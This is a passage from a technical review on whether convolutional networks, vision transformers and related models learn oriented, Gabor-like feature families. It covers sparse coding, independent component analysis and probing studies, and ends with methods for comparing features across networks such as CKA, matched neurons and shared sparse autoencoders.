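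Gopinath and colleagues suggest that the language model struggles because the angle is spread over so many features. They copied values from the features of one rotated image into those of another until the linear model predicted the first image's angle. For SigLIP, they had to copy at least 540,000 values.

However, the number depends on the method. The team used ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared weights. If two features carry the same signal, giving each a weight of ½ makes the penalty ¼ + ¼ = ½, while giving one a weight of 1 and the other 0 makes it 1. Ridge regression therefore spreads its weights over redundant features even if a few would be enough.

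Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, ran a better-controlled test of a different kind of rotation. They used photographs of products on a turntable, so the object turned about its vertical axis and different surfaces came into view. Their linear probes had to work on objects that were absent from training. The table shows the probes' results for three multimodal models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

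| Task | Probe on the image encoder | Probe just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 98.0–98.6 | 100 |
| Small, medium or large turn? | 28.0–30.2 | 15.4–31.5 |
| Which of nine angles? | 15.0–20.1 | 13.0–15.7 |

A score of 30 on the second task corresponds to about 53% correct, compared with 33% for guessing. The probe before the answer and the language model's output layer take the same vector as input, but the probe scored 17 to 19 points higher on this task. The vector therefore contained some information about the size of the turn that the output layer did not use.

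The probes had an advantage because they were trained on labelled examples of the task and the model was not. But the gap remained when Wang and colleagues trained the probes on a separate dataset. The probes and the model were about equally poor at exact angles, which means that much of the finer information was hard to recover even before the output layer.

The models' answers also showed a bias toward a few angles. On the exact-angle tasks, the three models answered 0°, 90° or 180° in 92 to 100% of cases, and in at least 97% when given no images. Wang and colleagues then trained a small decoder to make a rough estimate of the rotation from the image encoder. Adding this estimate to the question as text raised average accuracy over eight tasks by 7.9 to 12.6 points.

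These probes show that an angle, or part of it, can be recovered, but not which features carry it. A linear probe could recover the angle from Gabor-like units, features for whole objects or the positions of light and dark areas. To link the results to oriented features, researchers would need to identify such features in the encoder, remove them and measure whether the probe's predictions and the model's answers change.

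### Models without an image encoder

The open models in these probing studies all have separate encoders, which learned from images before the language model was attached. Without a separate encoder, the language model itself must learn to extract visual features. Fuyu-8B, which Adept released in 2023, is a simple example. It cuts the image into patches 30 pixels wide, and one linear map turns each patch into a token for the language model. A patch contains 30 × 30 × 3 = 2,700 numbers and a token has 4,096 entries, so the map can preserve every pixel and, as in ViT-B/16, does not have to learn Gabor filters.

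Many language models also let each token receive information only from earlier tokens. If image patches follow the same rule, row by row from the top left, a circuit that passes information between patches cannot be rotated by a half-turn. Suppose an edge feature at patch i contributes to a curve feature at a later patch j. After a half-turn of the image, the edge's patch comes after the curve's patch, so the edge feature can no longer contribute to the curve feature there. The rotated circuit has to collect its information at a different patch. Such a model could still learn curve detectors for every angle, but their connections could not all be rotated copies of one another. Models that let image patches exchange information in both directions avoid this restriction.

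Testing the patch filters would require open weights and the same precautions as for a ViT. Researchers should examine the first MLP's neurons as well as the filters, using edges at different offsets and gratings fine enough to fit several stripes inside a patch.

The best baseline would be the text-only language model that training started from, combined with a random patch map. Its blocks have structure from learning language but have never processed an image. If oriented units became more common or more sharply tuned during training on images, that would be evidence that the model learned them from visual data. The comparison would also show whether they form in the patch map or only in later layers.

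## Why oriented families appear: image statistics, shared weights and training

Nearly all the networks discussed so far learned from photographs, so the photographs themselves could explain their shared oriented features. Two other possible causes are the use of the same weights at many positions and the training task. Models that lack one of these factors help separate their effects.

### Sparse codes for patches of photographs

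The simplest such models have no convolution, no labels and only one layer of features. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field described each image patch I as a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ, and looked for patterns that could describe photographs with few active weights aᵢ. They minimised

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

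The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes spreading activity over many weights, and σ only sets the scale. Using |x|, log(1 + x²) or −exp(−x²) for S gave similar results. With |x|, the objective is close to that of a standard sparse autoencoder (SAE), so SAE features alone are weak evidence that a network has learned edges.

With S = log(1 + x²), the second term gives a penalty of 0.69 to a description that uses a single weight of 1, and 0.81 to one that uses two weights of 0.71, although both have the same total power. Minimizing this penalty therefore favors patterns that can describe an image on their own.

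Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. The patches were 16 pixels wide, as in ViT-B/16. All but a few broad patterns became localised and oriented, and each favoured a limited range of stripe widths. This range averaged 1.1 octaves, about a factor of two in frequency, compared with roughly 1.5 octaves for simple cells in the primary visual cortex. The patterns were 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about twice for the cells. A plot of the whole set shows many positions, orientations and scales, but the paper gives no measure of how evenly the patterns cover the angles.

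A control experiment shows that the Gabor-like shapes come from the photographs, not the algorithm. The same algorithm learned single pixels when trained on images made of a few random bright and dark pixels, and gratings when trained on images made of a few full-width gratings.

This model, like a ViT's patch embedding, applies the same patterns to patches from any part of a photograph, but it had to learn a separate pattern for each offset within a patch.

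### Why correlations between pixels are not enough

Earlier attempts to explain oriented cells used only second-order statistics, meaning the correlations between pairs of pixels. Let C be the covariance matrix of the patches and W a matrix with one filter per row. The filter outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance if

WᵀW = C⁻¹

If W satisfies this, so does QW for any orthogonal matrix Q, because (QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW. Correlations therefore determine the filters only up to a rotation, and something else has to select Q. The same freedom makes single filters in a ViT's patch embedding hard to interpret.

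Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, compared three ways of selecting it, using 17,595 patches, each 12 pixels wide, from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes:

| Method | Extra requirement | Resulting filters |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Filters at right angles to one another | Gratings that fill the patch |
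| Zero-phase whitening | A symmetric matrix W | Spots about one pixel wide with an opposite surround |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Outputs as independent as possible | Localised oriented filters, some of them Gabor-like, and some checkerboards |

The ICA algorithm passed each filter's output through an S-shaped function and adjusted the filters to maximise the joint entropy of the transformed values. This entropy is highest when the values are spread out and carry no information about one another. Starting from random weights gave similar filters.

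Only the third method uses more than pairwise correlations. This matters because a sharp edge is a sum of many waves whose phases line up at one point. The covariance matrix depends on how strong each wave is but not on whether the phases line up. Scrambling the phases of a photograph therefore removes its edges but leaves its covariance unchanged. Olshausen and Field report that principal components computed from scrambled images look identical to those from real photographs.

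In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996), Olshausen and Field demonstrate the same point with a picture of squiggly lines. They generated a new image that matched the joint statistics of all pairs of pixels up to 8 pixels apart, and it contained no lines. The lines reappeared when they matched the statistics of 3 × 3 blocks of pixels.

Sparsity uses this extra information. Describing one short edge with gratings that fill the patch takes many gratings, which must add up at the edge and cancel everywhere else. Describing it with single pixels takes one weight for every pixel along the edge. A localised, oriented pattern of about the right length needs only one weight. If images were Gaussian, meaning that their pairwise correlations described them completely, uncorrelated outputs would also be independent, and ICA could not distinguish one Q from another.

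The result does not depend on one particular algorithm. *Gaussian-binary restricted Boltzmann machines for modeling natural image statistics* describes a model with 196 hidden units, trained on patches 14 pixels wide. The model's filters look fairly similar to those from ICA, though the evidence is a picture of the filters.

It is less clear how much oriented filters improve the code. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009) notes that some earlier studies found little higher-order structure in photographs, while others reported that ICA removed more than twice as much redundancy as second-order methods. Finding oriented filters in a sparse code also does not show how useful they are to a network trained for a different objective.

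### Mixing patches without attention

MLP-Mixer and ResMLP are similar in structure to the ViT. Both cut an image into patches and apply the same linear map to each, but they replace attention with fixed weights between positions. *Are we ready for a new paradigm shift?* (2021), a survey of these networks, describes two kinds of layer. Channel-mixing layers use the same weights for every patch, like the MLPs in a ViT. Token-mixing layers combine patches, using the same weights for every channel (entry of the token) but a separate weight for each pair of positions.

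On a 14 × 14 grid of patches, a linear token-mixing layer like ResMLP's has 196² = 38,416 weights, one for each ordered pair of patches. If the layer were a convolution, each weight would depend only on the displacement between the two patches, so there would be at most 27² = 729 different values. If the learned weights look like a convolution, training must have produced that regularity.

*ResMLP* (2021) reports that some of the model's layers resemble convolutional filters, while sparse connections between distant patches appear as early as the second layer. This description is based on pictures of the weights. A simple measurement would compare how much of the weights' variation is explained by the displacement between patches alone, before and after training.

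*MLP-Mixer* (2021) also shows patch-embedding filters, which are Gabor-like and mostly coarse with 32-pixel patches, while most of those learned with 16-pixel patches have high frequencies and no clear structure. The paper reports this contrast for all model sizes. In the Base model, the contrast fits the earlier point that only the larger patches force the embedding to discard information.

Noisy-looking filters are more informative here than in a ViT. Let X contain one row per patch and one column per channel. The hidden units of a token-mixing layer compute σ(W₁X), where σ acts on every entry separately. If a matrix R rotates the channels, then in general

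σ(W₁XR) ≠ σ(W₁X)R

so a rotation of the channels changes what the network computes unless the layer itself changes form. The channels are therefore a privileged basis, and a hidden rotation cannot explain away the lack of structure. In this architecture, the individual filters for 16-pixel patches really do seem to lack a Gabor shape, although later layers may still combine them into edge detectors.

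### One token per pixel

A patch embedding can hold a spatial filter only because a patch contains several pixels. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) trained transformers with one token per pixel, so their embeddings cannot hold such filters. These models share the colour embedding, the query, key and value maps, and the MLPs across all pixels, but learn a separate position embedding for each pixel position.

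Each token starts with one colour, so an MLP cannot detect an edge until attention has brought in information from other pixels. Attention compares all pairs of tokens, which limits the method to small images. At 224 by 224 pixels, one attention head would compare about 2.5 billion pairs. These transformers reached good accuracy, so neither patches nor convolution is necessary for recognising images, but accuracy does not show whether the models contain units tuned to particular angles. Testing the MLP neurons with gratings before and after training would be a particularly clean way to find out, because the architecture has no built-in spatial filter.

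### Fully connected networks

A fully connected layer has even less structure, with a separate weight from every pixel to every unit. Ingrosso and Goldt show in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) that such a layer can learn localised filters from a classification task.

They generated smooth Gaussian noise z and passed each pixel through a saturating function ψ:

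x = ψ(gz)/Z(g)

A large gain g pushes most pixels towards one of two values, which creates sharp borders. Z(g) keeps the variance at 1. The network had to distinguish images with fine patterns from those with coarse ones. It had 100 hidden units and received new 28 × 28 images at every step.

The team measured how concentrated a unit's weights w are with the inverse participation ratio:

IPR = Σ wᵢ⁴ / (Σ wᵢ²)²

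If a unit has equal weights on n pixels and zero on the rest, the ratio is n/n² = 1/n. It ranges from about 0.001 for a unit that uses all 784 pixels equally to 1 for a unit that uses only one.

After training, the network classified over 98% of images correctly. About half of its units had become localised, and the others had become mixtures of extended waves. The team then trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same covariance but without the sharp borders. Its accuracy was only slightly lower, but no unit became localised. This is a stronger test than comparing photographs with noise, because the two datasets differ only in their higher-order statistics.

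A simplified model with one neuron shows where the effect comes from. Leaving out the averaging over classes, its weights change according to

dw/dt = αCw + β ΔT(w, w, w)

Here C contains the correlations between pairs of pixels, and ΔT contains the part of the four-pixel correlations that can't be derived from those pairs. For Gaussian images, ΔT is zero. The weights became localised when Ingrosso and Goldt kept the ΔT term, but spread out into a few waves when they removed it. So supervised learning produces local filters rather than extended waves for much the same reason as sparse coding does.

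The localised units were spread over the image and, in a one-dimensional version of the task, resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same data. The study measured localisation but not orientation. The two classes differ only in the coarseness of their patterns, so the network could distinguish them without detecting angles.

It is also uncertain how far the result applies to photographs. Ingrosso and Goldt note that fully connected networks do not develop convolutional structure by themselves in ordinary supervised image classification, but Olah and colleagues remark that fully connected networks trained on images repeatedly learn Gabor filters. These statements can both be true if some units become Gabor-like without meeting the much stricter requirement of forming a set of matching copies across the image. The training task may matter too, because most of the successes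 that Ingrosso and Goldt cite come from models trained without labels.

The amount of data may be another reason. One experiment with a fixed dataset used 100,000 images per input pixel, or 40 million images of 20 × 20 pixels. ImageNet has about a thirtieth as many images, each with far more pixels.

### How attention can learn which patches belong together

A transformer must learn which patches are neighbours before it can build a curve detector that spans several patches. *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (Jelassi, Sander and Li, 2022) proves that gradient descent can find groups of neighbouring patches in a simplified setting.

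In their artificial dataset, patches are divided into the same groups in every image. Each image has one informative group, in which every patch contains a pattern w, multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the image's label. In the other groups, some patches contain w with a random sign. These patches outnumber the informative ones, so adding up all the patches does not reliably identify the label. Adding up each group separately works because only the informative group has consistent signs.

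The simplified transformer has one attention head, whose weights depend only on position and not on the contents of the patches. Training goes through three stages:

1. The model begins to detect the pattern w, but it still adds up nearly all patches equally, so the misleading ones limit its accuracy.

2. The attention weights between patches of the same group receive a larger gradient than those between groups, and they grow.

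3. With the groups in place, detecting w becomes more useful, and the model strengthens it until it classifies almost every image correctly.

Jelassi and colleagues also prove that another transformer could solve the task without learning the groups, so the spatial structure results from how gradient descent proceeds and is not required for accuracy. In a separate experiment, they trained a transformer on independent Gaussian patches labelled by a small convolutional network. It reached a low error, but its position embeddings did not reflect the neighbourhoods that the labels depended on, so here too the data had to contain suitable structure for the transformer to learn them.

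They then tested real ViTs on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, after cutting every image into squares and rearranging the squares in the same way each time. Two convolutional networks did much worse when the squares were small. The ViT, which had patches 2 pixels wide, did equally well on normal and rearranged images. This follows from its architecture, since rearranging whole patches only changes the order of the tokens, and the position embeddings start out random. After training, these embeddings showed no local pattern in the rearranged image. But when the researchers put the squares back in their original places, neighbouring patches had similar embeddings, so the ViT had learned from the photographs alone which patches were originally neighbours.

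The theory leaves out attention that depends on an image's contents. This may not matter much, because a ViT-Tiny with purely positional attention reached 68.9% on ImageNet, compared with 71.9% with standard attention. The main gap for oriented features is that the theory has only one pattern, w, and does not include angle. It explains how a network can learn which patches to combine, but not why it would combine them into edges or curves.

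### Starting attention off as a convolution

If a ViT needs data to learn neighbourhoods, starting with them might help. In *Structured Initialization for Vision Transformers*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) set the initial query and key weights so that each attention head copies information from one randomly chosen nearby position. The architecture stays the same, and training can change these weights freely.

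They chose single positions because attention weights are always positive, while an ordinary convolutional filter has weights of both signs. A network can still build an edge detector from heads that each copy one patch. If one head copies the patch on the left and another copies the patch on the right, the next linear map can subtract one from the other to detect a vertical boundary.

Zheng and colleagues generalise this idea. Suppose a layer has D channels, its filters are f pixels wide, and the input contains only k independent patterns across its channels. If

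D ≥ k f²

then fixed random filters, followed by a learned mixture of the channels, can normally produce the same output as any trained filters of that size. With D = 768 and f = 3, this works for k up to 85. The argument leaves out nonlinear functions and skip connections, but it suggests why earlier researchers could freeze the spatial filters of some convolutional networks at random values with little harm. It also means that a layer can detect oriented patterns even if none of its spatial filters looks oriented.

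The new starting weights improved accuracy on several small and medium-sized datasets, including CIFAR-10 and Food-101, but made little difference on ImageNet. Built-in locality is therefore most useful when data are scarce, which agrees with the results of Dosovitskiy and colleagues. The comparison measured only accuracy, so it remains unknown whether the models also developed oriented units sooner or in greater numbers.

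### Training on simulated retinal waves

Orientation sensitivity can also develop without photographs. Before birth, waves of spontaneous activity travel across an animal's retina. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* describes small ViTs with four to six layers, trained on up to 160,000 frames of waves simulated with settings based on chicks. The images were 64 pixels wide, and the patches were 8 pixels wide. The models were trained to give similar representations to frames from the same 300-millisecond window and different representations to frames from other times.

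The team then showed the models black and white bars at ten angles from 0° to 90° and calculated how similar a layer's activations were for each pair of angles. They compared these similarities with an ideal pattern in which similarity halves with every 10° step. No layer matched this pattern well in untrained models, but the early layers did after training, and more training frames led to a closer match. The result held for all three model sizes.

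This measurement has an untrained baseline, but it describes whole layers after averaging over patches. As with the similarity score in *IRIS*, a good match does not show that the models contain oriented filters or a family of them. The angles also cover only half of the possible range. Because wave fronts have edges too, the experiment shows that photographs are unnecessary but does not show whether edges are.

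When the team scrambled the order of the frames, the early layers no longer became sensitive to edges. The individual images were unchanged, so image statistics alone were not enough with this training method. The team concludes that smooth movement over time is important. A simpler explanation, if the scrambling mixed frames from different windows, is that the model had to match unrelated images and so had nothing to learn. The description could also mean that the scrambling reordered the windows and the frames within them, but each window kept its own frames. The pairs would then have stayed the same, and the failure would be harder to explain. Training on the waves with a method that learns from single images, such as MAE, would show whether the waves need to move.

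### Why families can be uneven

Edges in the training images make oriented filters useful. A family of similar filters at many angles forms because edges occur at every angle and one filter can represent only a limited range of them. Rotational symmetry in the images would not produce a family by itself. If every image were equally likely to appear at any rotation, rotating all the patterns of a sparse code together would leave its average loss unchanged, so the rotated set would only be as good as the original.

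Photographs contain more horizontal and vertical edges than diagonal ones, because of horizons, tree trunks and buildings. Standard training usually mirrors images from left to right but seldom rotates them. Mirroring turns an edge at 30° into one at 150°, so it makes these two angles equally common, but it doesn't balance 30° with 60°, or horizontal edges with vertical ones. Similarly, it balances curves that open left with curves that open right, but not curves that open upwards with curves that open to the side.

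A rough calculation suggests that the resulting unevenness may be modest. Let p(θ) be the frequency of edges at angle θ and n(θ) the number of detectors per degree. The distance from an edge to the nearest detector's preferred angle is proportional to 1/n, so the average squared error is proportional to

∫ p(θ)/n(θ)² dθ

For a fixed total number of detectors, this error is smallest when n is proportional to the cube root of p. If horizontal edges were twice as common as diagonal ones, horizontal detectors would be only 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26 times as dense. A network does not directly minimise this error, but the calculation shows that an uneven mix of edge orientations in images need not produce equally uneven filter families. It also fits the results of Bertoni and colleagues, whose convolutional network learned fairly evenly spaced filters from upright photographs.

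Changing the rotations used in training would test this more directly. In the digit experiment by Bruintjes and colleagues, adding quarter turns to the training images changed equivariance only in the last part of a small convolutional network. But handwritten digits already contain strokes at many angles, so the quarter turns may have added little that was new to the early layers. For a stricter test, researchers could train the same ViT on upright photographs, on quarter turns and on random rotations, then compare the distribution of preferred angles in each layer. They would need to crop all images to a circle, since the corners of a rotated square would otherwise reveal the angle.

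Other kinds of augmentation may also affect the filters. *MLP-Mixer* reports that heavy augmentation strongly influenced the structure of its token-mixing units. But the models it compares were trained on different datasets, so the pictures alone cannot separate the effect of augmentation from that of the data.

### Convolutional networks without Gabor filters

Modern convolutional networks trained on photographs do not always learn Gabor filters. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) found different filters in depthwise convolutions, where each channel has its own small spatial filter and a separate layer then mixes the channels.

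The team collected over a million filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, and trained an autoencoder to describe each one with a single number. Most filters fell into a few recurring types, which appeared in all layers:

- a bright centre with a dark surround, or the reverse;
- the horizontal or vertical derivative of such a spot, which responds to edges;
- a cross with a bright or dark centre.

These types accounted for 95% of the filters in a small ConvNeXt and 97 to 98% in two versions of its successor, but only 57% in ConvMixer. The team counted a filter as a match if its cosine similarity to one of the autoencoder's patterns was at least 0.7. Such a match can be loose, because at that threshold the pattern explains only about half of the variation in the filter. But noise would almost never pass, because a similarity of 0.7 between random filters of this size is nearly five standard deviations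 from zero.

The edge filters among these types point along just two axes, with both signs. This is not a family that covers the angles. But a later layer can produce the missing ones, because for a round spot G,

∂G/∂θ = cos θ · ∂G/∂x + sin θ · ∂G/∂y

where the left side is the derivative in direction θ. This is the principle behind the earlier two-unit example of equivariance. For the formula to work in a depthwise network, the two filters must act on channels with similar content. The low number of independent patterns that Zheng and colleagues describe would make this common.

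Babaiee and colleagues left the first layer out of their analysis because they expected Gabor-like filters there, so their result does not contradict the usual picture of early vision. It shows that the same weight sharing and photographs can lead to different filters deeper in the network, depending on how the architecture splits computation between spatial filters and channel mixing.

### Which ingredients are necessary

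The strongest causal evidence comes from small models and may not carry over to large ones. A ViT trained on labels or captions has no explicit sparsity penalty, and edges could be useful to it for other reasons. Training two masked autoencoders, one on photographs and one on copies with scrambled phases, could test this. Both could learn to fill in missing patches from correlations, but only the first would be trained on images with edges. If oriented MLP neurons became much more common in the first model, the cause that Ingrosso and Goldt identified in a two-layer network would also apply to a transformer.

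| Ingredient | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Edges and other higher-order structure, with a sparse or independent code | Sufficient for localised, oriented filters at many angles |
| Correlations between pairs of pixels | Insufficient for localised filters in PCA and in a two-layer network |
| The same weights at every pixel position | Unnecessary for oriented filters, and insufficient to make Gabor filters the main type in every layer |
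| Locality built into the network or its starting weights | Helpful for accuracy when data are scarce |
| A trained patch embedding | Unnecessary for good accuracy, as the frozen random embeddings showed |
| Photographs | Unnecessary for orientation sensitivity in small ViTs |
| Rotated training images | Unnecessary for approximate families in convolutional networks, untested here for ViTs |

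## Testing whether convolutional networks and transformers share the same features

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes curve circuits in ViTs that look like those in InceptionV1, but researchers found the two sets with different methods and images. A more direct test is to show both networks the same images and compare their activations. Researchers have done this with whole layers, with single units, and with one dictionary of features for several networks.

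### Similarity of whole layers

Two layers rarely have the same number of units, and nothing indicates in advance which unit of one corresponds to which unit of the other. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids both problems by comparing how the layers relate images to one another. Let X contain one layer's activations for m images, one row per image, and let Y contain the other layer's activations for the same images. Each layer gives an m × m table of dot products between images:

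K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ

Centring these tables, which removes each layer's average activation, gives K′ and L′. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ K′ᵢⱼ L′ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ K′ᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ L′ᵢⱼ²)

CKA is 1 if the two similarity tables are the same apart from scale. Rotating a layer's axes has no effect, because (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XXᵀ for any orthogonal R. CKA therefore works in the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, but it cannot show whether two layers contain the same units.

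*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNets with ViTs, most of them trained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images. The ViTs reached similar early representations in fewer layers, where intermediate outputs within a block also count as layers. The lowest 60 layers of a ResNet-50 resembled about the lowest 25 of ViT-B/32. In a larger pair of models, the lowest 100 layers of a ResNet-152 were most similar to the lowest 30 of ViT-H/14.

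In the ViT's first block, the attention heads that gathered information from nearby patches were the most similar to early ResNet layers, and similarity fell steadily as the distance grew. This supports Dosovitskiy and colleagues' suggestion that local heads serve a similar function to early convolutions. But the larger ViTs did not learn local attention in their lower layers when trained only on ImageNet, so the resemblance may depend on the amount of data. Training on 3% of JFT-300M was enough to produce lower layers very similar to those trained on the full dataset, though 3% is still about 9 million images, roughly seven times as many as in ImageNet.

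None of these comparisons isolates orientation. CKA gives the most weight to the image properties that vary most in a layer, so two early layers could score highly because both represent colour and brightness.

Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, used a measure that depends only on nearest neighbours. For each of N images, they found the most similar image according to layer A and looked up its rank according to layer B:

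Δ(A → B) ≈ (2/N) × average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A

The measure is close to 0 if B preserves A's neighbours and about 1 if the order is random. With 10,000 images, an average rank of 500 gives 0.1. Across a ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network), a supervised ViT and DINOv2, early layers best predicted early layers and late layers best predicted late ones. The exception was iGPT, a transformer trained to predict the next pixel, whose layers were all very similar.

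To find out what the early layers have in common, Mahaut and Baroni grouped images by edge density, colour warmth and texture complexity. In the early layers of all four models, more than 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours belonged to at least one of the same groups as the image, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. Colour was especially important. Edge density is the fraction of pixels that lie on an edge at any angle, so this result does not show that the networks share orientation tuning.

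### Matching single units

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023), by Amil Dravid and colleagues, looks for individual units in different networks that have similar activation maps. The method runs two networks on the same images, resizes the units' maps to the same grid, and computes the correlation between every pair of units across all images and positions. Two units match if each is among the other's five most similar units.

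The paper matches units across three ResNet-50s (trained with labels, DINO and CLIP) and two ViTs (trained with DINO and MAE). It matches them indirectly, through an image generator (a GAN) that also supplies the 1,600 test images. A ResNet unit and a ViT unit count as shared only if both match the same unit in the generator.

About 50 shared concepts typically emerged for each dataset, including object parts, such as heads and hands, and simpler properties, such as colour, shading and contours. The paper mentions that several units may detect edges at once. But a unit can follow the contour of a dog without preferring any orientation, and the paper does not measure any unit's response to different angles.

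The method could also miss early oriented units that the networks do share. It drops any feature that the generator lacks, even if every ResNet and ViT has it. The networks' grids also differ in resolution. An early ResNet map may have 56 × 56 positions, so one patch in a 14 × 14 ViT grid covers 16 of them. If the activations at those 16 positions varied independently, no map interpolated from the ViT's grid could account for more than about 1/16 of the variation, which limits the correlation to about 0.25. Real maps are smoother, but the coarser grid will still lower correlations more for thin edges than for large objects.

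In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test, counting two neurons as shared only if each was the other's best match. They compared OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio (a masked autoencoder) with image-generating diffusion transformers, using 50,000 generated images. The number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the proportion shared falls to about 40% of what it was.

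These models are all transformers, so the study does not settle whether convolutional networks share their units. But it adds an important control, because the matching rule, as described, sets no minimum correlation. If the similarities between two sets of N units were independent random numbers, about N/2 pairs would still be each other's best match. Dravid and colleagues found very few matches between untrained networks, probably because real similarities are not independent and a few units can be the best match for many others. The matches in trained networks therefore reflect learning.

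### One dictionary for several networks

Instead of matching features after finding them, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE on several networks. Each network i has its own encoder and its own dictionary D⁽ⁱ⁾, but they all use the same list of features. At each training step, the method picks one network at random, encodes its activations A⁽ⁱ⁾ into a sparse code Z, and uses that code to reconstruct the activations of every network for the same image patches:

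Z = TopK(W⁽ⁱ⁾(A⁽ⁱ⁾ − b⁽ⁱ⁾))

loss = Σⱼ ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − Z D⁽ʲ⁾‖

Feature 300, for example, then refers to the same entry of the code in every network. It counts as shared if it is active for the same patches no matter which network supplies the activations.

The team compared 6,144 features across three networks: DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised ViT. More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three, but this is a weak criterion because a feature could be active equally often on different patches. A stricter test is whether a feature is active in all three networks at the same time. About 27% of a feature's activations in DINOv2 also occurred in the other two networks, compared with 34% in SigLIP and 33% in the supervised ViT. For the roughly 100 most important features, the overlap was 50 to 80%.

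Images generated to strongly activate two of the shared features show curves and crosses. DINOv2's version of the curve feature responds more strongly to larger curves. The team did not measure tuning to angle, and all the activations came from the final layer of vision transformers, so the study provides no evidence about early layers or convolutional networks. The method could include both if researchers put their activations on a common grid.

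### Missing matches between sparse autoencoders

If researchers train separate SAEs on a convolutional network and a ViT and find no matching curve features, the mismatch may come from the SAEs rather than the networks. Paulo and Belrose found that, in language models, two SAEs can learn different features from the same activations when only their random starting weights differ. Similarly, only 23 to 38% of the shared dictionary's features had a close counterpart in an SAE that Thasarathan and colleagues trained on one of the networks alone.

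Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features at least do the same thing in vision encoders. Li trained five SAEs on the same layer, matched their features by direction, and removed each feature and its match separately. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the resulting changes in the encoder's output, the error is

ε = Σ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ‖δ₁‖²

and a pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. For example, a match that changes the output in the same direction but by half as much just passes. The share of passing pairs was 12% in layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% in layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% in layer 11 of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. When Li shuffled the matches, no pairs passed.

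These figures could serve as a baseline for comparing architectures. If two SAEs trained on the same ViT layer share 12% of their features, a similar overlap between a ViT and a convolutional network would not show that the networks differ. Researchers should train several SAEs on each network and test whether SAEs from different networks share fewer features than SAEs from the same network.

### Matches that come from the pixels

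The opposite error is also possible, because two early layers can match without having learned anything in common. Suppose they apply invertible matrices M₁ and M₂ to the pixels p of a patch, so that their activations are a = M₁p and b = M₂p. Then

b = M₂M₁⁻¹a

A linear map predicts every activation of one layer from the other, even if both matrices are random, so accurate prediction doesn't show that the networks share features. A shared dictionary has the same weakness, because a sparse autoencoder may recover edges from any layer that preserves the pixels.

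CKA is stricter, since it allows only rotations and changes of overall scale. But a wide random layer roughly preserves the distances between patches, so two such layers can still have a high CKA. Raghu and colleagues found that a trained ViT also preserves some information about its input. Even in the final block, most patch tokens were more similar to the pixels of their own patch than to those of other patches.

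A comparison of early layers therefore needs the same two baselines as the SAE curve detectors: raw pixels and untrained networks. Training has produced shared structure only if the trained networks are more similar to each other than we would expect from these baselines.

### Two families offset by half a step

Even with good baselines, researchers must decide whether to match individual units or feature families. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015, cited in the review in *Contravariance Theory*, 2026) found that separately trained networks share some individual features. They also share whole subspaces, which each network divides among its units differently. Orientation is a simple example of such a subspace.

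Suppose two networks each have eight units whose preferred orientations are 22.5° apart. The first network's units prefer 0°, 22.5°, 45° and so on, while the second's prefer 11.25°, 33.75°, 56.25° and so on. All have the bell-shaped tuning curve

r(θ) = exp(4[cos 2(θ − θ_pref) − 1])

which falls to half its height 17° from the peak. Every unit lies midway between two units of the other network, and its correlation with each of them over all angles is 0.81. The best single match therefore explains only 65% of the variation in its tuning curve. If a match required a correlation of 0.9, the networks would share no units.

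Requiring each unit to be the other's best match gives an arbitrary answer. Each unit has two equally good partners, so small measurement errors determine which one counts as the best. If these errors are independent, each of the 16 neighbouring pairs has a one-in-three chance of being a mutual best match, which gives about five matches on average. The remaining units in each network appear unshared, although they are no different from the matched ones.

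The two sets are nearly equivalent as families, since a weighted sum of all eight units in one network explains 98% of the variation in any unit of the other. A smooth tuning curve consists mainly of a few broad waves (cos 2θ, cos 4θ, cos 6θ and the matching sines), and eight evenly spaced units can produce these almost exactly, whatever angle the first one prefers. The families differ mainly in the next wave, where one can produce only cos 8θ and the other only sin 8θ. That wave accounts for 1.3% of the variation.

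The result depends on how much the tuning curves overlap. If the curves fall to half their height at 12° instead of 17°, the best single match explains 46% of the variation and the whole family explains 84%.

There is no obvious reason why a network would learn units at 0° and 22.5° rather than at 11.25° and 33.75°, and the angles it learns may depend on its random starting weights. Treating two families as different because their angles differ would therefore mistake an accident of training for an effect of architecture, which is a good reason to compare whole families.

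### What unit-level matches add

Comparing whole families can be too lenient, however. Suppose the second network has only two units, one responding as cos 2θ and the other as sin 2θ. It has no family of bell-shaped detectors, yet CKA gives it a high score:

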